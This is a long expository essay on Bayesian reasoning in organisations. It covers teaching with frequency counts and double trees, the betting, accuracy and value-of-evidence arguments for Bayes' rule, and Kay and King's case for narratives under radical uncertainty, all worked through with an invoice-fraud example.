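When a vendor's brochure or a laboratory report gives a firm percentages, somebody has to convert them into counts, which people can learn to do. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists, 21% of whom correctly interpreted a positive mammogram from percentages. After training in converting percentages into counts, 87% did.

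People seem to forget the formula faster than they forget how to draw grids or trees of counts. In a 2001 experiment that Fenwick and colleagues describe, people who had learned to put numbers into Bayes' rule got about 60% of answers right just after training, but only about 20% five weeks later. People who had learned to draw grids or trees kept scoring high. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio found the same pattern among 113 students. The groups scored equally at first, but the formula group did worse after four weeks. But when the 2001 experimenters offered a reward for remembering, people who had learned the formula still got about 70% right, and some of them had practised. Someone who uses the formula every week may therefore not forget it. Fenwick and colleagues also report that Korean medical students who already knew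 the formula often did at least as well with it as with trees of counts.

A larger and more recent trial makes the case for counts look weaker. Steib, Büchter and colleagues, in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The tests gave probabilities and no diagram, so the students had to draw their own. They started at about 15% correct. These are the estimated gains, in percentage points, for a student of average mathematical achievement:

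| Course | Just after the course | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 57 | 42 |
| Probability tree, as taught in schools | 43 | 23 |
| Counts without a diagram | 41 | 19 |
| Unit square with counts | 39 | 18 |
| No course | 11 | 10 |

A unit square shows each group as an area. A double tree divides the total into fraudulent and honest invoices from the top and into flagged and unflagged ones from the bottom, and the two divisions meet at four counts in the middle. The double-tree course clearly worked best, but students taught with counts and no double tree did no better than those taught the ordinary probability tree. Eight weeks later, half of the students who had learned the double tree still drew it with counts, while only 22% of the unit-square group still drew a unit square. Students with better mathematics grades generally learned more, although just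 after the course the double tree had worked about equally well for everyone.

People given a finished diagram don't have to remember how to draw it. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which advanced medical students read their answers off completed double trees. The students were right 73% of the time when the trees showed probabilities and 80% when they showed counts. The choice between probabilities and counts mattered much less when students had the diagram in front of them.

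### Why counts help, and whether a firm needs to know

Cosmides and Tooby argue that the human mind evolved to take in frequencies because our ancestors encountered events one at a time, not as percentages. On the rival *nested-sets* account, counts help because they show when one group is part of another. A reader can see that the 9 flagged frauds are among the 98 flagged invoices, and any other presentation that makes this equally clear should work as well.

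The two accounts disagree about whether a report must use whole numbers. On the nested-sets account, it should be enough to write that 0.9% of all invoices are flagged frauds and 8.9% are flagged but honest. The evidence is mixed. Fenwick and colleagues cite a training experiment in which wording about chances worked as well as wording about frequencies when both came with diagrams. Brase and Hill (2015), who favour the evolutionary account, reply in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* that the word "chances" is ambiguous. They report that people who read it as frequencies do better than those who read it as probabilities.

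The two accounts also differ on who will benefit. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer explain in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* that the evolutionary account predicts people will process frequencies automatically, whereas the nested-sets account predicts they will have to think about the groups. Chapman and Liu's results fit the second account better, so a firm should not assume that everyone will understand counts without explanation. Otherwise, firms need not wait for the dispute to be settled. Brase and Hill themselves say that researchers largely agree on how to make these problems easier and argue mainly about why the methods work. Both accounts support using a table of counts with its totals filled in.

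### What a better table can and cannot solve

A table is enough when the same kind of case recurs and someone records each outcome, as is often true of fraud alerts, defective parts and failed quality checks. In such work, the evidence that people misjudge percentages supports better record-keeping and clearer reports, but gives little reason to make staff calculate posteriors.

The table is no longer reliable when the base rate changes. In the office where one invoice in ten is fraudulent, 53% of flagged invoices would be frauds, so the old count of 9 in 98 would be badly wrong and an analyst would have to build a new table from the 90% hit rate and the 9% false-alarm rate. Those two percentages have an advantage over the counts because they still apply in the new office, provided the screen works equally well there. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports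 a related laboratory result. When a question concerned a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if asked for a probability than for a frequency.

Tables also become unmanageable when there are many signs. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, extended the method to problems with several signs and found that it still helped. But every yes-or-no sign doubles the number of counts. Ten signs and two hypotheses require 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 counts, and a firm with 1,000 invoices would leave most of the cells empty. Multiplying likelihood ratios needs only one ratio for each sign, so the formula can handle many signs, provided that they are independent given each hypothesis.

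For many of an organisation's larger decisions, nobody has the counts. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, point out that outside textbook problems information usually does not come as numbers. A board considering a merger has no set of identical mergers to count. It can pick a reference class, but the estimate depends heavily on which one it picks. In an example from Cosmides and Tooby, the same woman's yearly risk of breast cancer is 4%, 11% or 22%, depending on which group of women she is compared with. The board could still write "of 100 mergers like this one, 30 would succeed". That is easier to reason with than "30%", but it does not make a guessed figure more reliable.

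## What the theoretical arguments for Bayesian updating prove

The psychologists who ran these experiments judged answers by Bayes' rule. Philosophers and statisticians have tried to prove that this is the right standard, and their proofs do not require a table of counts. A board considering a merger might therefore hope that the proofs justify calculating even from guessed figures. The betting argument and the accuracy argument compare plans for responding to evidence. Good's theorem concerns the value of evidence to someone who updates by the rule.

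### The betting argument

Assume that a person who gives something a 20% probability will pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if it is true, or will sell that ticket for the same price. The clerk knows the firm's figures: out of 1,000 invoices, the screen flags 9 fraudulent ones and 89 honest ones. But the clerk plans to give any flagged invoice a 50% chance of being fraudulent. A bookmaker who knows this offers three bets on the next invoice:

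1. Before the screen runs, the clerk sells a ticket for $9. If the screen flags the invoice, the ticket pays $98 for a fraud and nothing for an honest invoice. If there is no flag, the clerk refunds the $9.
2. Also before the screen runs, the clerk pays $3.92 for a ticket that pays $40 if the screen flags the invoice.
3. If the screen flags the invoice, the clerk pays $49 for a ticket that pays $98 if it is fraudulent.

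The clerk considers every price fair at the time. The first is 9/98 of $98, the second is 9.8% of $40, and the third is half of $98. These are the clerk's gains and losses:

| | Flag, fraudulent | Flag, honest | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$89.00 | +$9.00 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$36.08 | +$36.08 | −$3.92 |
| Bet 3 | +$49.00 | −$49.00 | no bet |
| Total | −$3.92 | −$3.92 | −$3.92 |

The clerk loses $3.92 whatever happens. In effect, the clerk sells a ticket for $9 and buys it back for $49, and the second bet spreads the loss to cases with no flag. If the clerk planned to say 3% instead, the bookmaker would reverse the bets and still win. If the clerk planned to say 9/98, the two prices would match and the bookmaker could not guarantee a profit.

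The philosopher David Lewis (2010), in *Why conditionalize?*, recalls writing the argument in 1972 as a course handout. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission. The money mainly serves to expose the fault, which is that the clerk's prior and plan imply two prices for the same ticket, and someone who never bets can have the same fault.

The bookmaker has to know a plan in advance, and so cannot reliably profit from a clerk who makes up a figure on seeing the flag. The argument therefore applies to plans for changing one's mind, not to every actual change. It suits organisations fairly well, since a written procedure for handling alerts is such a plan.

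Betting arguments of this form may also prove too much. Reflection is the principle that people's present probabilities should match the ones they expect to hold later. According to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, a similar set of bets supports this principle, although there are compelling counterexamples to it. For example, a clerk who expects to be tired and suspicious by evening has no reason to be suspicious now. Philosophers who accept Lewis's argument therefore need to explain why it succeeds where the argument for Reflection fails, and they disagree about the explanation.

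### The accuracy argument

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replaced money with closeness to the truth. Suppose the clerk will state the same probability of fraud, q, for every flagged invoice. The penalty is the squared distance between q and the truth, counting a fraud as 1 and an honest invoice as 0. This is the Brier score, the best-known scoring rule. The clerk's own prior implies 9 frauds among the 98 flagged invoices, so the expected total penalty is

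9(1 − q)² + 89q² = 8.17 + 98(q − 9/98)²

The last term is zero if q is 9/98 and positive otherwise. The clerk should therefore expect a penalty of 8.17 from following Bayes' rule, 24.5 from saying 50% and 72.2 from saying 90%.

Greaves and Wallace proved that updating by Bayes' rule has the best expected accuracy whenever, under the scoring rule, anyone with coherent probabilities expects them to score better than any others. Some penalties don't meet this condition. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the expected total would be 9 + 80q, and the clerk would do best to call every flagged invoice certainly honest.

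The calculation uses the old prior to judge the new probabilities. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, ask why we should judge them by a prior that lacks the new evidence. They add that a plan with a poor expected score may still turn out well, just as a lottery ticket may win, so choosing such a plan is unwise but not inconsistent.

Their own argument scores the prior and the plan together. For any pair that violates Bayes' rule, they prove that some pair that obeys it is more accurate in every possible case. Here is the clerk's pair beside one that beats it. The penalties add up the squared errors for all three possibilities, once before the screen runs and once after:

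| | Clerk's pair | Consistent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: flag, fraudulent | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Prior: flag, honest | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Prior: no flag | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Planned probability of fraud after a flag | 50% | 46.7% |
| Penalty if flag, fraudulent | 2.304 | 2.277 |
| Penalty if flag, honest | 2.144 | 2.130 |
| Penalty if no flag | 0.0176 | 0.0166 |

The consistent pair has a lower penalty than the original pair in all three cases, but it keeps most of the clerk's bad plan and distorts the good prior to match. The proof shows that the clerk's prior and plan are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. On this firm's invoices, a clerk who kept the prior and changed the plan to 9/98 would have an average penalty of 0.195, compared with 0.227 for the original pair and 0.225 for the consistent pair in the table. Showing that this correction is better requires the firm's records as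 well as the theorem.

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in the proof. Pettigrew and Briggs's further claim, that no pair obeying Bayes' rule can lose out in this way, fails for a clerk who is certain that the screen will never flag anything. The clerk can plan an absurd response to a flag without breaking the rule, even though a more sensible response would be at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. Nielsen showed that a slightly weaker claim holds and that the argument can be repaired. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, dispute the broader assumption that accuracy is all that matters in a belief.

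### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who updates by Bayes' rule can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less if each is correct for the evidence behind it. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

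Take the clerk's earlier choice between paying an invoice and checking it, at $5,000 for each fraud paid and $200 for each check. For 1,000 invoices, the expected costs are:

| | 98 flagged | 902 not flagged | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without checking | $45,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Check first | $19,600 | $180,400 | $200,000 |
| Cheaper option for each group | $19,600 | $5,000 | $24,600 |

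Without the screen, the clerk has to treat all the invoices alike, and the cheaper policy is to pay them all, at a cost of $50,000. With the screen, the clerk checks the flagged ones and pays the rest, which costs $24,600. The proof generalises this comparison. Choosing the best option separately for each possible result is at least as good as choosing one option for every result, because the clerk can still choose the same option each time. In symbols, with f(j, k) as the contribution of option j to expected utility when the result is k:

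Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal if the same option is best whatever the result. If each check costs $1,000, paying is cheaper for both groups, so the flags are worth nothing but do no harm.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that the benefit of free evidence is only expected, since any particular piece of evidence may mislead. Evidence also counts as free only if gathering it takes no time and forgoes no other opportunities, conditions that few organisations can meet. Ayer's puzzle was partly about evidence that people already have. Good answered that looking something up in one's own records is also an observation, so it too is worth making if it uses negligible resources.

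*The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, makes two more assumptions explicit. The first is that gathering information doesn't change what the decision depends on. Costello violates this in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The second is that the decision-maker is certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option.

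The last assumption matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and the clerk treats every flagged invoice as 50% likely to be fraudulent. The clerk will check all 98 for $98,000, and the firm will still lose $5,000 to the fraud the screen missed. The total is $103,000, compared with $50,000 without the screen. Free evidence can harm people who misread it, so a firm may do better to fix how its staff read alerts before giving them more alerts.

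### What the proofs assume

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, sets out the assumptions that the standard arguments share. A single person already has a prior, and the set of hypotheses stays the same. The person learns with certainty one statement from a list of mutually exclusive statements that they could have written beforehand, and they already have a probability for each. Their plan for updating must name exactly one response to each statement.

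The output of a fraud screen fits this description well, as do Pettigrew's examples of checking a bank balance and asking an expert a yes-or-no question. A rumour about a supplier fits it badly, because the clerk may not be sure what the rumour was, let alone have assigned it a probability in advance. A type of fraud that nobody had imagined violates the assumption of fixed hypotheses, and the objection from radical uncertainty starts from cases like this.

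Some of these assumptions can be weakened. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, refused to call himself a Bayesian if that meant always updating on a certainty. Skyrms describes his alternative for evidence that is merely probable. Suppose that a colleague reads out the screen's result over a bad telephone line, and the clerk is 80% sure that the word was "flagged". The clerk takes a weighted average of the two possible posteriors:

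0.8 × 9.2% + 0.2 × 0.1% ≈ 7.4%

This works if the call changes only the clerk's confidence that there was a flag, not what the clerk would infer from one. Skyrms reports that Paul Graves extended Good's theorem to updates of this kind.

Other kinds of imprecision are harder to accommodate. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. A glance reveals the position only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can narrow it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer now thinks an even number is 67% likely, though 53 is odd. Whenever the hand is at an even number, the viewer similarly thinks an odd number is more likely. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet on either that pays $1 if correct will therefore buy the losing bet after looking, and would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers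 dispute whether this is the right account of what a glance reveals. Still, the example undermines the idea that free evidence is always worth having.

### Coherence is not accuracy

Even where every assumption holds, the proofs do not test the prior against the facts. The clerk who started from a base rate of 50% and updated to 91% would pass. The bookmaker could not exploit this clerk, who would also expect 91% to be the most accurate answer. Using the same squared penalty as before, here is how three clerks would actually do on the firm's 98 flagged invoices:

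| Prior | Probability after a flag | Consistent with Bayes' rule? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | Yes | 8.2 |
| 1% | 50% | No | 24.5 |
| 50% | 91% | Yes | 73.6 |

The clerk who breaks the rule is much more accurate than the clerk who follows it from a bad prior. An inconsistent plan always loses to some consistent plan, but it can beat many other consistent plans. Pettigrew notes that subjective Bayesianism gives people wide freedom in choosing a prior but very little in how they update it. The theorems therefore give little protection to an organisation with a poor prior, and the prior, which they take as given, is the figure that most needs checking.

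The proofs also don't require anyone to calculate. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky points out that theorems about ideal decision-making require people only to act as if they had worked out the numbers, just as someone can eat roughly the same number of calories each day without counting them. An experienced auditor who looks at a flagged invoice and says "about one in eleven" satisfies the theorems as fully as an analyst who calculates that figure in a spreadsheet. Experiments are needed to find out whether the spreadsheet is more accurate than the auditor.

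### Whose prior?

People in an organisation can have different priors. For example, the finance director might put the chance that an invoice is fraudulent at 1%, while the head of audit puts it at 10%. If both agree that a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by ten, a flag raises the director's probability to 9% and the auditor's to 53%. When a check costs $1,000, the threshold for checking is 20%, so the director would pay the invoice and the auditor would check it. Both sets of probabilities are coherent, and the theorems provide no way to choose between them.

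The firm can also be certain to lose money even if neither the director nor the auditor has made a mistake. An outsider could buy a ticket from the director for $1 that pays $100 if the invoice is fraudulent, then sell it to the auditor for $10. The firm loses $9 whether or not there was fraud. Something similar can happen without an outsider if two departments set prices using different estimates of the same risk.

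If the firm averages the director's and the auditor's probabilities, the result depends on whether it does so before or after updating. The average of their priors, 1% and 10%, is 5.5%, and updating that on the flag gives 37%. If each of them updates first and the firm then averages their posteriors, the result is 31%. A committee that averages its members' latest opinions can therefore break Bayes' rule even though every member follows it. The firm can avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives 25% in either order. This makes the committee consistent, but it does not show that the director and the auditor deserve equal weight, or that either of them is right.

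For fraud alerts, the sensible solution is to replace both opinions with the firm's own fraud rate, because records are usually a better guide than opinions. None of the three arguments proves that records are better. For a merger, the directors can still disagree about which past mergers to use as the reference class, and those who favour the deal can pick a group with a high success rate.

Good's theorem also requires a single scale of utility, but people in an organisation want different things. A purchasing manager who wants to keep a supplier happy may prefer that nobody run the screen, because the finance director would act on the result. That preference can be coherent even though the evidence is free. Sometimes an organisation also has good reasons to leave evidence unused. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz defends using all the evidence on the basis of Good's proof,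 and discusses an apparent conflict with political demands against discrimination, for example over information about an applicant's sex. An employer that ignores such information may be giving up some predictive accuracy for fairness, and the theorem has no bearing on whether that is a good trade.

### The defender's reply

A defender of formal updating can accept all this and argue that explicit numbers make mistakes easier to find. If the director says "pay it" and the auditor says "check it", they may argue without discovering why they disagree. If they write down their inputs, they can see that they agree about the screen but disagree about the base rate, and someone can look up last year's frauds. Karnofsky makes a similar case for separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. He adds that people can lie about their probabilities to protect a hidden interest,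 but that this should eventually give them a poor prediction record.

An organisation can also use Bayes' rule to check its estimates for inconsistency. If a clerk accepts the firm's base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate, but says a flagged invoice is 50% likely to be fraudulent when those rates imply a different probability, the four figures cannot all be right. Someone should find out which one to change. The 50% may be wrong, or the clerk may have seen something in these invoices that the official base rate leaves out. The accuracy proof of Pettigrew and Briggs supports this use of the rule, since it shows that the figures are jointly flawed without showing which one is wrong.

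I think this reply is incomplete, because both halves of it have limits. A coherence check cannot catch errors that are consistent with one another, such as the prior of 50% and the posterior of 91%. Building a record of prediction takes many forecasts, and a board may decide on only a few mergers in a decade. Karnofsky himself thinks the full exercise is too unwieldy for most decisions, and recommends it mainly for important ones with a fairly clear goal.

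The reply also supports a looser procedure than strict updating. Pettigrew and Briggs compare a change of mind to buying cinema tickets in the morning and selling them at a small loss in the afternoon. The person would have been better off not buying them, but selling them is not irrational if they no longer want to go. Similarly, a firm that discovers its 1% base rate came from a faulty database should replace the figure rather than keep updating it with likelihood ratios. Staff therefore need permission to revise a prior, but they should have to record why, since anyone who dislikes a posterior could otherwise adjust the prior until they get the answer they want.

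## The theoretical objection from unlisted possibilities, and the case for narratives

The proofs in favour of Bayes' rule assume that the decision-maker has a complete list of possibilities. Nobody can list every possibility for a merger or a new product, and some economists and psychologists conclude that people should use stories instead of probabilities for such decisions.

### Small worlds

Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each published a book on this distinction in 1921. Knight used the word "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure, and thought that entrepreneurs' profits come from the kind they cannot measure. Keynes made a similar distinction. In a 1937 article, he described the weather as only moderately uncertain, but saw no scientific basis for any probability about the price of copper in twenty years' time.

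Most later economists dropped the distinction, as Kay (2020) recounts in *Radical Uncertainty*, an article about the book of the same name he wrote with Mervyn King. By the 1960s Milton Friedman was treating people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

The statistician L. J. Savage, whose 1954 axioms underlie much of this work, thought people could plan every response in advance only in *small worlds*, where they can list every situation they might face and its probability. His son Sam Savage recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* that his father contrasted this kind of planning ("Look before you leap") with waiting ("You can cross that bridge when you come to it"). The elder Savage considered even a picnic too complicated to plan fully. A merger is more complicated still, so he would not have expected the theory to apply to it directly.

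In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King give the smartphone as an example of a large world. In 2000 nobody knew what a smartphone was, so nobody could have forecast how many people would buy one in 2020. But Kay stresses that radical uncertainty extends beyond inventions and shocks that nobody could imagine. More often, people can imagine some of what might happen and disagree about the rest.

A 2026 blog review, datascienceconfidential's *Reading ‘Radical Uncertainty’*, distinguishes not knowing the possible outcomes from not knowing their probabilities. A bookmaker setting World Cup odds knows every possible result but still has to estimate how likely each one is.

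### A missing hypothesis

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, imagine the head of a toaster company who is thinking of making blenders. She lists three hypotheses and gives them priors of 40%, 35% and 25%. Suppose that her engineers then build a working prototype and that focus groups like it. With some invented likelihoods, and treating the two pieces of evidence as independent given each hypothesis, she gets:

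| Hypothesis | Prior | P(prototype works) | P(focus groups like it) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cannot engineer the blender | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.020 | 8% |
| It cannot market the blender | 35% | 90% | 20% | 0.063 | 24% |
| The blender succeeds | 25% | 90% | 80% | 0.180 | 68% |

Her arithmetic is correct and her probabilities are coherent, but as Johnson and colleagues point out, she has forgotten that competitors might enter the market or regulators might block the product. Suppose a rival plans a cheaper blender that would ruin hers. A better-informed manager would have given this a prior of 20% and reduced the other three priors by a fifth. The rival's plans don't affect the prototype or the focus groups, so the evidence is just as probable if the rival is coming as if the blender will succeed. The posterior for success is then 41% instead of 68%, and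 the posterior for the rival is also 41%.

More evidence of the same kind makes the mistake larger. Better prototypes and more positive focus groups would push her original figure towards 100%, but the correct figure only towards 50%.

Her finding that success is about three times as probable as a marketing failure still holds when the rival is added to the list, because the odds between two hypotheses do not depend on the others. Her mistake is to assume that the three hypotheses cover everything that could happen.

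Johnson and colleagues also see problems with her other inputs. Nobody has designed this product before, so it is hard to say why the prior for an engineering failure should be 40% rather than 20% or 70%. She also has to guess how likely a particular focus group comment would be if the blender were going to succeed.

### The reference narrative

Kay and King advise against inventing numbers to fill such gaps. They want the manager to start by asking "What is going on here?", which means looking for the best explanation of the facts she has. She then forms a *reference narrative*, a realistic account of how her plan will unfold. They define a risk as an imaginable event that could derail this narrative. Finally, she makes the plan robust to different futures and resilient to events she has not foreseen.

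She might find that shops want to buy all their kitchen appliances from one supplier. Her reference narrative could be that the blender goes on sale in the spring, in shops that already stock her toasters, and breaks even in its second year. A late prototype, a safety recall or a rival could prevent this. Kay recommends two protections that engineers use. Modularity allows one part of a system to fail without the rest failing too, and redundancy means having more spare capacity than seems necessary. The manager could keep the blender on a separate production line and hold enough cash to survive a year's delay.

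The cash helps whether the delay comes from a rival, a regulator or something nobody has thought of. This is an advantage over the calculation, because she can protect the company without completing the list. In his own summary of *Radical Uncertainty*, King makes the same argument about banks. Before the financial crisis they had run down their liquid assets and had little capital to absorb losses, which left the system vulnerable. People could have seen the value of larger reserves without predicting the crisis.

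But reserves cost money, and the method does not settle how large they should be. If the manager keeps enough cash for a one-year delay but not a three-year one, she is judging, at least roughly, that a three-year delay is improbable. Kay accepts that the plan will probably not be optimal, and follows the economist Herbert Simon in saying that real decision-makers look for an outcome that is good enough. The manager still has to decide which dangers a good enough plan should withstand.

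### How a story leads to action

Kay and King advise organisations on what to do, whereas Johnson and colleagues developed *conviction narrative theory* to explain what people already do when they have no probabilities to work with. Johnson and colleagues define a narrative as a mental representation that combines causes, the order of events, analogies and a sense of what is good or bad.

According to the theory, the manager first looks for a narrative that explains the evidence. She might see her company as innovative or as complacent, and she uses rules of thumb to settle on whichever account feels right. She then uses this narrative to imagine what will happen if she launches the blender. People typically imagine one future for each option rather than averaging over several. Her feelings about that future guide her choice, since excitement draws her towards the launch and anxiety puts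 her off. She also passes parts of the narrative on to her colleagues. Once they accept it, they can coordinate their work and keep going through months of doubt.

The engineers could not work out what to build next from a posterior of 41%. But the theory describes how people decide and does not prove that they decide well. In *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought* (2022), a reply to 27 commentaries, Johnson and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce a general theory of the right choice under radical uncertainty. They still think that narratives mostly serve people well, partly because people can revise a narrative when acting on it goes badly. A company that launches one new product in a decade has few chances to revise its narrative this way.

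Conviction can also lead people to ignore evidence. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, distinguish an integrated state of mind from a divided one. People in an integrated state stay committed to a narrative while remaining open to evidence against it, whereas people in a divided state cling to the narrative until events force them to give it up.

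The manager's narrative could leave out the rival just as easily as her list of hypotheses did. Several commentators complained that the theory does not explain where narratives come from, and Johnson and colleagues admit that they have no detailed account. They answer that Bayesian theories have the same gap, because something other than probabilistic reasoning must supply the hypotheses. They are right, but this makes the missing hypothesis a problem for narratives as well as for Bayes' rule. Another commentator, Nick Chater, suspects that people make up narratives afterwards to justify their decisions, which is also Kay's complaint about models. Johnson and colleagues accept that this happens but argue that narratives cause decisions too.

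### Irrelevant details

Stories can also make people worse at using the evidence they have. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 379 people at the University of Siena. Each participant estimated which of two possibilities was true and revised the estimate over ten rounds as new signals arrived. More accurate estimates earned more money. Participants knew that each round had a 45% chance of a signal favouring the truth, a 30% chance of one favouring the alternative, and a 25% chance of one equally probable either way. An informative signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.30, or 1.5. An uninformative one has a ratio of 1, so Bayes' rule requires no change to the estimate.

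The experimenters presented the same problem in three ways. The first group saw coloured balls drawn from an urn, with white balls as the uninformative signals. The second read about a series of thefts with two suspects. Informative clues named one suspect, and uninformative clues gave details of the investigation that mentioned neither. The third group read the same story, but instead of each uninformative clue they saw a message that there was no new information.

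| | Urn | Story with irrelevant clues | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 128 | 112 |
| Share of uninformative signals after which people revised | 63.6% | 76.3% | 61.7% |
| Average deviation from Bayes' rule after an uninformative signal (percentage points) | 10.3 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
| Average deviation after an informative signal (percentage points) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 10.8 |
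| Participants who typically updated on informative signals but reset to 50% after uninformative ones | 21.6% | 36.7% | 8.9% |

The resets to exactly 50% are the most striking result. Someone who started at 50% and has seen four more clues against one suspect than against the other should put the probability that the first suspect is guilty at 84% (odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1). Going back to 50% discards that evidence. In the urn group and the group with irrelevant clues, people's next estimates suggest that on average they carried on from 50% rather than returning to their earlier view.

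To see how much resets might slow learning, Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who followed Bayes' rule except that they reset as often as each group had. With no resets, half of the simulated people became 95% sure of one answer or the other within 40 signals. This took 42 signals at the third group's reset rate, 61 at the urn group's, and 74 at the rate of the group that read irrelevant clues.

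The errors came mainly from details that looked like clues, not from the story itself. After uninformative signals, people who read the story with plain messages stayed closer to Bayes' rule than people who saw balls from an urn. At each level of accumulated evidence, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people reset between the urn and the story with irrelevant clues, but replacing those clues with plain messages reduced resets by 15 to 28 percentage points. A firm can remove such details from its reports. An investigator who reports everything the team did may leave the reader less certain than one who reports only what bears on the fraud.

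The experiment does not test Kay and King's advice, because the participants knew both possibilities and all the probabilities. They were in a small world, where they could have done the calculation.

### Putting probabilities into the story

Savage agrees with Kay and King that nobody can model an economy like a game of dice, but he thinks narratives also fail if their writers do not understand probability. When he was learning to fly gliders, he could not control the aircraft until his instructor made him look out of the window instead of at the instruments. He would choose the window over the instruments if he had to, but he prefers to have both.

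This is a parable, not evidence, but simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose the reference narrative for the blender has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of going to plan if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole narrative comes true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It will probably not happen, even though every step is likely and the story makes sense. Someone who imagines a single future for each option can easily miss this.

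datascienceconfidential looked for a case in which Kay and King's method would beat a Bayesian forecast. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C have true probabilities of 3%, 7% and 90%, but that only A and B have ever happened. A Bayesian who relies on the past gives A 33% and B 67%. Someone with a reference narrative gives B 50% and keeps the other 50% for the unforeseen. The total squared distance from the true probabilities is 1.26 for the Bayesian and 1.25 for the narrative, even though the 50% kept back earns no credit for C. The reviewer calls the example contrived. The narrative's small advantage also comes entirely from the reserve. A Bayesian who kept back 50% and divided the rest between A and B in the same proportions as before would do better than either, at 1.15.

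A reserve of this kind is a *catch-all hypothesis*. For the blender it would be "it fails for a reason that is not on the list". Suppose that the manager gives this a prior of 20% and reduces the others by a fifth. To update, she needs to know how probable the good prototype and focus groups would be if the blender were going to fail for a reason that she has not thought of. Call this probability c. She cannot estimate it, but she can still write:

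P(success | evidence) = 0.144 / (0.2104 + 0.2 × c)

Here 0.144 is the product for success with its smaller prior, and 0.2104 is the sum of the products for the three listed hypotheses. Since c must be between 0 and 1, the probability of success is between 35% and 68%.

A catch-all hypothesis is useful only alongside a specific one. A forum post, *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, recommends having at least one concrete hypothesis, and preferably two. In its example, detectives who have no idea how anyone could have committed a murder cannot say how probable the evidence would be if a particular suspect were guilty. The post concludes that calculating would be premature. Kay and King's opening question therefore fits well with Bayes' rule, as the step before it.

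The 20% may be a guess. Karnofsky, who favours explicit probabilities, warns about "modesty probabilities", the 1% or 10% that people give to unlikely events because they don't know how to justify a lower figure. He also thinks that people who rely on explicit probabilities undervalue knowledge that is hard to put into predictions. For example, a manager may expect problems if one employee has two bosses, because successful organisations rarely use that structure, but be unable to say what will go wrong. A catch-all can express some of this knowledge, and a firm with good records could base the catch-all's probability on how many of its earlier plans failed for reasons that nobody had listed.

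### No probability, or an imprecise one?

Kay rejects the betting argument for Bayes' rule on the grounds that rational people do not bet on most things, and that someone who offers a bet usually knows more than the person who takes it. Refusing to bet is a good way to avoid losing to a bookmaker, but an organisation still has to make decisions. If launching the blender costs $3 million and success would bring in $10 million, a company that judges only by expected profit should launch when the probability of success is above 30%. If it decides not to launch, it is acting as if the probability were lower, even if nobody has stated one.

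A probability estimate can be a range instead of a single figure. Karnofsky imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are commercially available by 2030. He would not pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so he puts his probability between 20% and 80%. Someone with no idea at all would refuse to buy or sell at any price, which amounts to a range from 0 to 100%.

Kay and King's examples include both missing and imprecise probabilities. They observe that nobody could have given a probability for the invention of the wheel beforehand, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it. King also describes the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30% to 95% that bin Laden was there, and Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". In this case the list of possibilities was complete, because bin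 Laden was either in the compound or not, and only the probability was imprecise. The range could still be useful. If Obama had thought the raid worthwhile at any probability above 25%, all the estimates would have supported it. If his threshold had been 50%, he would have known that his advisers disagreed about whether the probability was high enough.

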